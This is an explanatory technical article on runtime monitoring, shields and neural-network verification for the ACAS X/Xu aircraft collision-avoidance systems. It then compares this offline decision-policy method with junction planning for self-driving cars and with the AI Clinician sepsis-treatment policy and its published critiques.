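- The model monitor checks afterwards whether the level changed as predicted. If the controller chose an inflow of 0.3 and the level is 9.9 litres instead of 9.8, the valve or the sensor is not working as modelled.

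The prediction monitor gives the system time to react, but only if engineers can bound the model's error. Checking only for an overflow would be useless because the alarm would come after the accident.

The formulas also assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not use. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) therefore generated machine code with its own proof of correctness and tested it on ordinary robot hardware. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the monitors to systems that cannot measure everything exactly.

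A monitor derived from an idealised model will raise many false alarms. Platzer's model of a bouncing ball assumes that the ball loses no energy when it bounces, so every real ball violates the monitor derived from it. The simplest safe-region proofs for ACAS X assume that the intruder keeps a constant vertical rate, and a monitor based on them would raise an alarm whenever the intruder began to level off. A monitor based on the later proof, which lets the intruder accelerate, would raise fewer false alarms, but the safe regions in that proof are smaller, so fewer advisories would be provably safe.

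### Testing the model's probabilities

The MDP behind the table treats some behaviour as improbable but possible, so one second of such behaviour is only weak evidence that the model is wrong. A statistical monitor therefore collects evidence over several seconds. Each second, it calculates the probability of the observed change under an alternative model, such as one in which the pilot never responds, and divides it by the probability under the offline model. It multiplies these ratios together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds a threshold.

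Suppose that one pilot in ten never responds to an advisory, and that each of the others, until they respond, has a probability of 1/5 of starting to do so each second. The probability that one of these other pilots has not responded after n seconds is 0.8ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the probability that a pilot who has not responded after n seconds never will.

| Seconds without a response | Probability of this delay for a pilot who will respond | Probability that the pilot will never respond |
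|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.328 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.107 | 51% |
| 15 | 0.035 | 76% |

A statistician might treat a probability of 0.035 as good evidence that something is wrong, but that evidence comes late. If the system issues its advisory 15 seconds into a 40-second encounter and the pilot does not respond for another 15 seconds, only 10 seconds remain to act. Even then, there is a 24% chance that the pilot is just slow.

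A lack of response is weak evidence that a pilot will never respond, because each second without one is only 1.25 times as probable for such a pilot as for one who behaves as the model assumes. A monitor that required a likelihood ratio of 100 would need 21 seconds. Movement in the wrong direction is much easier to detect. If each second's measurement is four times as probable for a pilot who is disobeying the advisory as for one who is not, the ratio passes 100 in four seconds. But the monitor has to include disobedience as a possibility, which the compliance filter for ACAS X did not. Analysts can find much smaller errors in the model by pooling thousands of recorded advisories, while a monitor in flight has data from only one encounter.

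### Checking the operating conditions

Engineers can also list the conditions for which they designed the system and have the monitor check them every second. Pagetti (2023) defines these conditions for ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, as ranges of its inputs. For an early prototype, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives a distance of up to 60,760 ft, an own speed of 100 to 1,200 ft/s and an intruder speed of up to 1,200 ft/s. If a measurement falls outside its range, the monitor can hand over without waiting for more evidence.

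Range checks miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz, Corso and Moss, therefore covers ways to learn the operating conditions from data, such as measuring a new state's distance from the nearest known states. Neither method can detect a condition that the system does not measure. At Überlingen, every input could have been within range while a controller told one crew to do the opposite of what TCAS advised.

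### Blocking an action or switching controllers

A shield checks each action before it takes effect and replaces it if it is unsafe. A Simplex-style switch, named after a 1990s architecture, passes control to a simpler, verified controller until the danger is over. Both let engineers use a complicated controller that they cannot verify. In aircraft collision avoidance, the system checks each second whether the proposed action would leave the aircraft in a state from which the verified controller could still avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and intervenes if it would not.

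In the worked example from the previous section, an intruder 300 ft above is outside the safe region for a climb. If the table selected a climb there, a shield would replace it with a provably safe descent.

Comparing the ACAS X table with the safe regions suggests how often a shield would intervene. In the grid states with no advisory in force, a shield that accepted only advice that was safe forever would have overruled the table nearly 8% of the time, while one that also accepted "safeable" advice would have done so less than 0.5% of the time. Where no advisory was provably safe, a shield would have had no better advisory to substitute.

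### When to hand over, and to what

A monitor that runs every second makes 3,600 checks an hour. Even with a false-alarm probability of one in a million per check, it would hand over to the fallback needlessly about once every 280 flight hours. That is about 40% as often as TCAS issued resolution advisories in the Boston radar records. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor slower to detect a real problem and more likely to miss it.

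Engineers can choose the threshold by comparing the consequences, as they do for an alert. Suppose an autopilot can take over from the silent pilot in the example above, with these invented risks of an NMAC:

| Decision | Pilot is only slow | Pilot will never respond |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pilot in control | 0.1% | 5% |
| Let the autopilot take over | 1% | 1% |

The autopilot should take over once the probability that the pilot will never respond exceeds about 18%, which happens after four seconds of silence. At that point, 41% of the pilots who were going to respond would still be silent, and the autopilot would take control from them unnecessarily. The early takeover is still justified because an unnecessary takeover adds 0.9 percentage points of risk, while failing to take over from an unresponsive pilot adds 4. If pilots disliked the takeovers enough to switch the system off, the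 calculation would have to include that too.

The fallback also has to be safe at the moment of handover. The inflow to the water tank can be stopped, but an aircraft cannot stop mid-flight, and withdrawing an advisory may leave it on a collision course. The altitude limit in TCAS, which was in effect in the Washington collision, works like a check of operating conditions in which the fallback is to issue no resolution advisory.

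Simpler rules, such as those of TCAS, would at least keep giving advice. They would not help with a faulty altimeter, because they would use the same wrong altitude as the table. They could also choose a different direction from the table after the own aircraft has already sent an equipped intruder a message ruling out one direction, so the fallback would have to take over the coordination messages as well as the advisory. Because no controller can avoid a collision from every state, the monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still avoid one.

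### Neural networks in place of the table

In collision avoidance, the most thoroughly studied use of these ideas is with neural networks that replace the ACAS Xu table. These networks approximate early prototypes, not the system in the published standard, so their faults are not evidence of faults in that system.

To fit the prototype's horizontal table of more than 2 GB into existing aircraft computers, Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to calculate the scores of the five advisories from the state. The network had about 600,000 adjustable parameters and needed 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the space. It gave a different advisory from the table in 2% of grid states, or about 2.4 million, compared with more than 6% for earlier decision trees of up to 100 MB.

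Ordinary training would have made the scores accurate without preserving the decisions, because the two best advisories often have almost the same score and a small error can reverse their order. Julian and colleagues therefore penalized errors more heavily when they made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better. This raised agreement on turns from 72–74% to 90–94%.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had fewer near midair collisions (NMACs) than the table, 1.27 per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.55. The table used the value at the nearest grid point, while the network's output changed smoothly between points. But the network took 50 times as long as the table to compute an advisory. The researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. These were about as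 fast as the table.

The first small networks performed worse than the table for two reasons. First, the table's penalty for ending an advisory too early created a sudden jump in the scores that the networks could not copy. The penalty was therefore removed from the training data, and the system added it in flight. Second, online costs had too little effect because the special training had widened the gap between the best advisory and the others. Including the online costs when determining the best advisory for training solved this. The following results come from 10 million encounters. A split advisory is one that the system withdraws too early and then has to issue again.

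| Version | NMACs per million | Encounters with a reversal | Encounters with a split advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 147 | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First small networks | 185 | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Final small networks | 145 | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The difference between 147 and 145 could be due to chance. In these simulations, the final networks were about as safe as the table and produced more reversals and fewer split advisories.

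### Checking every input

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program of the same name that can prove statements about all the inputs a network accepts. Each of the 300 units in one of the small networks either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. For any given combination of these two cases across the units, the network reduces to a set of linear equations. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check, so Reluplex treats the two cases separately only for units where it has to.

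The researchers tested ten properties. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. One property failed in 35 networks, but they judged the behaviour acceptable. The program ran out of time on another property. It also found a real error in a network used when the previous advisory was a weak left turn. With a large vertical separation, the network should have continued that turn or ended the advisory, but for some inputs it gave different advice from the table.

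Such properties concern a single decision, so a network can satisfy all of them and still lead an aircraft into a collision several decisions later. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, used a stricter test based on the safe regions. They trained nine networks on a simplified vertical system, which they say is not the one that will fly on real aircraft. They looked for cases where no later advisory could make the network's choice safe, although a different choice could have been made safe. Reluplex found such a case in 3,957 of 42,032 searches (9.4%). Most involved the advisory "clear of conflict".

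In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) used ModelPlex as an offline test. If a network satisfies the monitor's formula for every relevant input, the network can never cause the formula to fail in flight. For intruders in level flight, they proved this for two of eight vertical networks. In each of the other six, they found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe advice. In one case, the network reversed a climb advisory and caused an NMAC six seconds later. The two successful proofs do not cover "clear of conflict", the advisory behind most of the earlier failures.

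### Collisions over whole encounters

Bak and Tran examined complete encounters with the ACAS Xu networks. They assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flew straight. Their program started from every possible near mid-air collision (NMAC) and worked backwards second by second, looking for a path from a starting point beyond the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, it rounded the inputs before running the network. The researchers then replayed any NMAC it found without rounding the inputs.

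Bak and Tran found real collisions within a minute. In one, the own aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the network turned it back. Random simulation rarely finds such cases. In encounters where the aircraft were changing their vertical separation, 1.5 million simulations found an average of only 0.07 collisions. They tested the networks alone, so some of the faults may come from the original table.

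The researchers proved the rounded version safe when the own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. A monitor could enforce that speed range, but it would be of little practical use because even 1,000 ft/s, about 590 knots, is faster than airliners normally cruise. The researchers also found another collision at 964 ft/s.

Safety also depends on the assumption that the intruder flies straight. In simulations from *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023), about 8 encounters per million ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with 411 to 599 per million when it turned steadily. Sheikhi and Bak considered a proof for the networks' full range of conditions beyond the tools available at the time.

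Engineers can repair some faults without abandoning the networks. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved that simplified vertical and horizontal networks were safe for aircraft whose movements stayed within set limits. When they widened the limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters, which they corrected by using online costs or lowering the cost of alerting.

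### Going back to the table

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, accept that the networks will sometimes be wrong and keep part of the table as a fallback:

1. Engineers divide the inputs into boxes with the table's grid points at their corners.
2. For each box, they list the advisories that the table gives at the corners. A verification program finds out whether the network could give any other advisory inside the box.
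3. They mark every box where it could, or where the program cannot rule this out, and keep the table's entries for those boxes.
4. In flight, the system checks whether the current state is in a marked box. If so, it uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

This case suits a monitor well. The engineers know in advance where the network may depart from the table, so the system does not have to wait for evidence of a departure. The fallback is the logic that the network was meant to copy.

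The researchers tested the design for level flight at one fixed speed for each aircraft, which gave 304,000 boxes. A fast, approximate program handled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and exact programs took another 48 to 63 hours for the rest. At 24 bytes per box, the list of marked boxes took up 974 kB (about 40,000 boxes) for the earlier networks and about 4 kB (fewer than 200 boxes) for each of two new designs. The 24 bytes cover only a box's position, so the table entries would need some extra space.

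The full range of inputs has about 36.8 billion boxes, and checking them all at the same speed would take more than 600 years on one computer. The researchers argued that slower aircraft usually receive similar advice, but this argument is much weaker than a proof.

The check also compares only the best advisory, not the scores, so it does not guarantee agreement when the system has to account for several intruders or an uncertain position. Agreement with the table does not prove that the advice is safe, because the network may reproduce a fault in the table.

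The decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues are now an alternative to the networks that needs no such fallback. They match the table at every grid point and take up less than 15 MB in total, but they handle only one intruder. The networks still have an advantage for an aircraft that may meet several, but the published agreement check does not cover that use.

### Standards for monitored systems

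ASTM International's aviation standard F3269 describes a practice for run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a complex function and a recovery function takes over if necessary. Manufacturers can use it to limit the behaviour of software that they cannot fully verify.

Rules for the networks themselves are less settled. Traditional certification traces each part of the software back to a written requirement, but a network's behaviour comes from its training data. EASA was still developing guidelines for certifying such systems in January 2025, according to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025). The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have a joint group working on a standard for machine learning in aviation. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* uses ACAS Xu to show how a manufacturer might argue that it complies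 with that standard.

That argument is easier to make here than for most networks because the table specifies the correct advice at every grid point. A network that recognises aircraft in camera images has no such reference, so engineers cannot mark in advance every input it will get wrong. Its monitor would have to rely on operating conditions or statistical evidence, which involve delays and false alarms.

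## The same method in driving and medicine

Researchers have also tried solving decision problems in advance for self-driving cars and hospital patients, but the method fits these cases less well than it fits an encounter between two aircraft. A car at a junction may meet any number of other road users, and no one has reliable equations for how a very sick patient will respond to a drug.

### A small problem for each road user

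If one other vehicle takes 1,000 states to describe, five take 10¹⁵, far too many for a table. Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein (2017), in *Online Decision-Making for Scalable Autonomous Systems*, avoid this by solving only small problems with one road user each. Their design, called MODIA, works as follows:

1. Offline, engineers define a few decision problems, such as crossing a junction when one other vehicle or one pedestrian is nearby. A computer solves each problem and stores the policy.
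2. On the road, the car creates a copy of the matching problem for every road user it detects. Three vehicles and a pedestrian lead to three copies of the vehicle problem and one of the pedestrian problem.
3. Each copy has its own belief state and recommends an action: stop, edge forward or go.
4. The car takes the most cautious recommendation. One "stop" overrules any number of "go" recommendations.

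The copies and the rule for combining them have the same role as online costs in ACAS X. Here, they compensate for the unknown number of road users.

The small problems are POMDPs, so their policies can take into account the information an action provides. For example, edging forward may give the car's sensors a view past a parked lorry. QMDP, the lookup rule in ACAS X, does not count that benefit when selecting an action.

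Wray and colleagues evaluated the design in six scenarios in a realistic vehicle simulator and also ran it on a prototype self-driving car. The prototype run shows that the method works with real sensors and in real time, but it was far too small to measure a collision rate.

### When stopping is the wrong choice

The most cautious action is not always the safest. Suppose the car is halfway across a junction, with a pedestrian near the junction's exit and another vehicle approaching from the side. The penalties in this example are invented.

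| Road user | Cost of stopping | Cost of going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Vehicle from the side | 0.200 | 0.020 |

Stopping scores very slightly better than going in the pedestrian problem, and going scores much better than stopping in the vehicle problem. MODIA's rule makes the car stop in the path of the other vehicle. If the car instead compared the highest cost of each action, as ACAS X does with several intruders, it would go. MODIA's rule is easy to check, though, and does not require engineers to put the costs of different problems on one scale.

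The rule can also keep the car waiting too long. If each of eight road users independently has a 10% chance of triggering a "stop" at a given moment, the car can move only 43% of the time.

Each small problem also models its road user as if the others were absent. When a pedestrian steps in front of an oncoming car, the car brakes and may block the junction. The vehicle problem doesn't include the pedestrian, so it predicts that the car will drive on and clear the way. A better rule for combining the recommendations would not help, because the one from the vehicle problem is already wrong.

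Bouton, in *Utility Decomposition for Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, also worked on combining solutions for separate road users, and wrote that a scalable method should handle blocked views and interaction between road users. Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues used a different method, Multi-Policy Decision-Making, which chooses from a short list of behaviours, such as following a lane or turning at a junction. During operation, the system simulates each behaviour, including how other road users would react, and picks the best.

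Other junction planners also moved the computation online. *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (2017) describes a planner that selects each action by sampling possible futures, for a car waiting at a T-junction without traffic lights. In *Parameter Adjustments in POMDP-Based Trajectory Planning for Unsignalized Intersections*, Kollarcik and Hanzalek (2024) used another approximate solver, Adaptive Belief Tree, for a car that has to cross without the right of way.

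An online planner can jointly model the road users actually present, but it has to finish its calculation while the traffic is moving. It also lacks the finite table that let engineers check ACAS X state by state before anyone flew it.

### A treatment policy counted from hospital records

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they disagree on the doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues computed a policy for both treatments from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one Boston hospital.

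They divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps, with 48 variables such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar measurements, and each group became a state. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 actions. The transition probabilities are simple fractions:

> T(s, a, s′) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

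N(s, a) is the number of times patients in state s received treatment a, and N(s, a, s′) is how many of those times they were in state s′ four hours later. Death has a cost of 100 and survival has a cost of −100.

A hospital stay has no countdown like the one in an aircraft encounter, and a patient can return to an earlier state, so the researchers could not simply work backwards from the end. They used policy iteration. The computer starts with a random policy π and calculates the expected cost from every state if doctors always follow it:

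> J(s) = sum over s′ of T(s, π(s), s′) × [ C(s′) + 0.99 × J(s′) ]

C(s′) is the cost of reaching s′, which is zero unless the patient dies or is discharged. The factor 0.99 gives slightly less weight to later outcomes. In each state, the computer then switches to the action with the lowest expected cost. It repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

On records from 128 other hospitals, the researchers estimated an average cost of −84.5 for the computed policy and −56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. Ignoring the discount, these costs would correspond to a mortality of about 8% under the policy and 22% under the doctors. They also noted that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce mortality. The claim that changing only the doses of two existing treatments could reduce mortality this much would need very strong evidence.

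### What the 750 states hide

Two patients in the same state can differ in ways that matter to a doctor. In an invented example, a state contains 500 mild and 500 severe cases that the recorded measurements do not distinguish. A drug helps both groups, and doctors give it mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths if treated | Untreated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
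| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Whole state | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Counting deaths in the whole state makes the drug appear to nearly double mortality. This is called confounding, and more records of the same kind would not correct it. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, which Komorowski co-wrote, therefore asks whether a model has all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions, such as a patient's heart condition and what happened over the last 24 hours.

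The four-hour steps hide the order of events. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, point out that within one step a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor is given. The record may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor together, which makes it look sensible to give the drug to patients with normal pressure.

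Some of the fractions also rest on very few patients. The researchers built the model from 13,666 admissions with about 14 steps each. That gives roughly 190,000 observations for 18,750 combinations of state and action, or about ten per combination. They excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, but chance could still distort the remaining fractions.

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the policy from the published code and found a state in which the patients' measurements were mostly normal and doctors usually gave 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. Of the 161 patients treated that way, 148 survived. The policy instead recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, a combination that only six patients had received, all of whom survived. But if the aggressive treatment made no difference and each patient had the usual 92% chance of survival, all six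 would still survive about 60% of the time. Choosing the best of up to 25 actions in every state favours treatments that had good results by chance.

Ji and colleagues found the same problem in other states. They examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended treatment, which account for 26% of the transitions in the data. Doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, while the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the 100.

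Ji and colleagues also compared simulated treatment with two patients' full medical notes. One patient was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors had almost stopped giving her fluids and vasopressors. The policy would have restarted both at higher doses, probably raising her risk of fluid in the lungs. The other patient had advanced lung cancer. He was alive after 90 days in all five simulations, but in reality he died, and fluids and vasopressors could not have treated his cancer. They suspected that the model's state contained too little information about underlying illnesses.

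### Judging a policy from past patients

No one had treated patients with the new policy, so Komorowski and colleagues estimated its results by giving different weights to existing records. The method, importance sampling, is the same one that engineers use to simulate rare aircraft encounters. Each patient's weight is

> w = product over t of π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received at step t, and π₀(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that doctors would. For this calculation, the researchers had the policy choose its recommended treatment 99% of the time and another treatment 1% of the time. If that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single disagreement with the doctors divides a record's weight by about 2,400, assuming doctors were equally likely to choose either treatment.

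The estimate can therefore depend on a few patients. If doctors independently agreed with the policy half the time at each step, only one patient in 16,384 would receive the recommended treatment at all 14 steps. The 3,417 patients set aside from the Boston data would probably include none.

Jeter and colleagues argued that this method leaves out the hardest cases, because a policy that treats very sick patients differently from their doctors is hardly judged on those patients. They noted that, in the original paper, a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors in most of the 500 models the researchers built.

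Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the score for giving no drugs came from the healthiest patients, who had needed none. They argued that the same bias could not explain their own policy's score, because that policy recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. This answers the objection that the policy scores well by recommending no treatment. But they also concede that the method can rank an obviously bad policy above the doctors, so a high score is weak evidence for any policy.

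The reply was more convincing about the critics' own experiment. Jeter and colleagues used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and built a different model with one-hour steps. They presented one patient whose low blood pressure would have gone untreated for hours under their model. Komorowski and colleagues objected that a single case from another model proves nothing about theirs. The replication by Ji and colleagues is harder to dismiss because it used the original code.

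Jeter and colleagues had also seen no evidence that the model fits the data. In response, the developers simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' usual treatment. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average record lasted 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42.

Ji and colleagues found a fault that the matching averages had hidden. Many records stop at the end of the observation period while the patient is still in intensive care, but the model treats the last step as a discharge or death, so it predicts too many early departures. Among simulated patients who were discharged and survived, 52.8% left while still on vasopressors, compared with 4.9% in the training records.

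The developers described the policy as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for prospective trials.

### Later studies and the doctor's part

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, later studied a narrower decision, which was when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor for patients already on norepinephrine. They used one-hour steps and included short-term measures such as blood pressure as well as survival. In records from 227 other hospitals, their rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while 31% actually received it.

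Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital, with an odds ratio of 0.81. If 40% of the other patients died, about 35% of these patients would have died. The researchers tested whether confounding could explain the result, for example by looking for an effect on an outcome that the drug could not influence. But the data did not include the source of the infection, and the study was not a trial. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah cautioned that the study does not show that the method makes better decisions than clinicians.

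Randomised trials are a reason to be cautious about large predicted benefits. According to *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026), trials that compared generous with restricted fluids in sepsis found no difference in outcomes. Individual patients may still benefit from different amounts, but a model can help only if it identifies those patients correctly.

Shorter steps do not fully solve the timing problem either. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* describes a simulated trial in which policies trained on fixed time steps performed poorly when decisions came at irregular intervals. Tests on past records did not reveal this weakness if the researchers had divided the records into the same steps.

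The original sepsis policy has moved slowly towards clinical use. In an earlier study, off-duty doctors reviewed its advice on batches of patient data. The registry entry for Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next stage, in which the system would run in real time in four intensive care units, with an estimated 64 participants. A 2026 copy of the entry lists the study as not yet enrolling. The study would test feasibility before a randomised trial, so it would not show whether the policy saves lives.

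In all these proposals, a doctor decides whether to follow the advice and so provides the online correction. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, measured how well this works. In the records of 6,928 patients, an AI system's recommendations were better overall than the original treatment but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions to make. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice.

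The doctors corrected much of the bad advice, but they still missed the best treatment in nearly half the decisions. No one can write down their correction or test it in advance, as they can with an online cost. The doctor also needs time to think and knowledge that the model does not include, such as the presence of a tumour, and a pilot with 20 seconds left has much less of both.

### Conditions for the method to transfer

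Aircraft collision avoidance has five features that make an offline table practical. Driving shares some of them, and sepsis treatment shares very few.

| Feature | Two aircraft | Car at a junction | Sepsis patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few state variables | Five in the vertical model | Few per road user, but any number of road users | 48 recorded variables, with important ones missing |
| Known physics | Yes, apart from the pilots' choices | Yes for vehicles, but not for drivers' intentions | No, the response to treatment is estimated from records |
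| Short episodes | About 40 seconds | Usually seconds or minutes | Up to 72 hours of treatment, judged by survival at 90 days |
| Good simulator | Yes, with checks in flight | Partly, depending on the model of other drivers | No, it comes from the same kind of records as the policy |
| Tolerable default action | No advisory, which is usually safe | Stopping, except in the path of traffic | The doctor's usual treatment |

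Known physics and a good simulator matter most because they let engineers discover the other problems. A simulated aircraft can expose faults in the logic table because its flight does not depend on the table. A simulated patient built from hospital records, however, has the same confounding as the policy. *Medical world models* (2026) warns that learned simulators can amplify such bias and calls for prospective validation.

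A tolerable default action limits the harm from gaps that remain in the model. A shield can stop a car before it enters a junction, but intensive care has no equivalent, because withholding a vasopressor can kill a patient, and so can giving too much. The safest fallback is to defer to a doctor, so the system cannot replace the doctor's judgement where its model is weakest.

Some medical problems are closer to the aircraft case. A machine that adjusts a vasopressor to hold blood pressure at a target gets a measurable response within minutes. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge such systems but argue that they leave the harder question open, because doctors do not know which target is best, and treatments that improved short-term measurements have sometimes worsened long-term survival. Unlike an NMAC at the end of a 40-second encounter, which is clearly a failure, a normal blood pressure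 after an hour may not show whether the treatment has helped.
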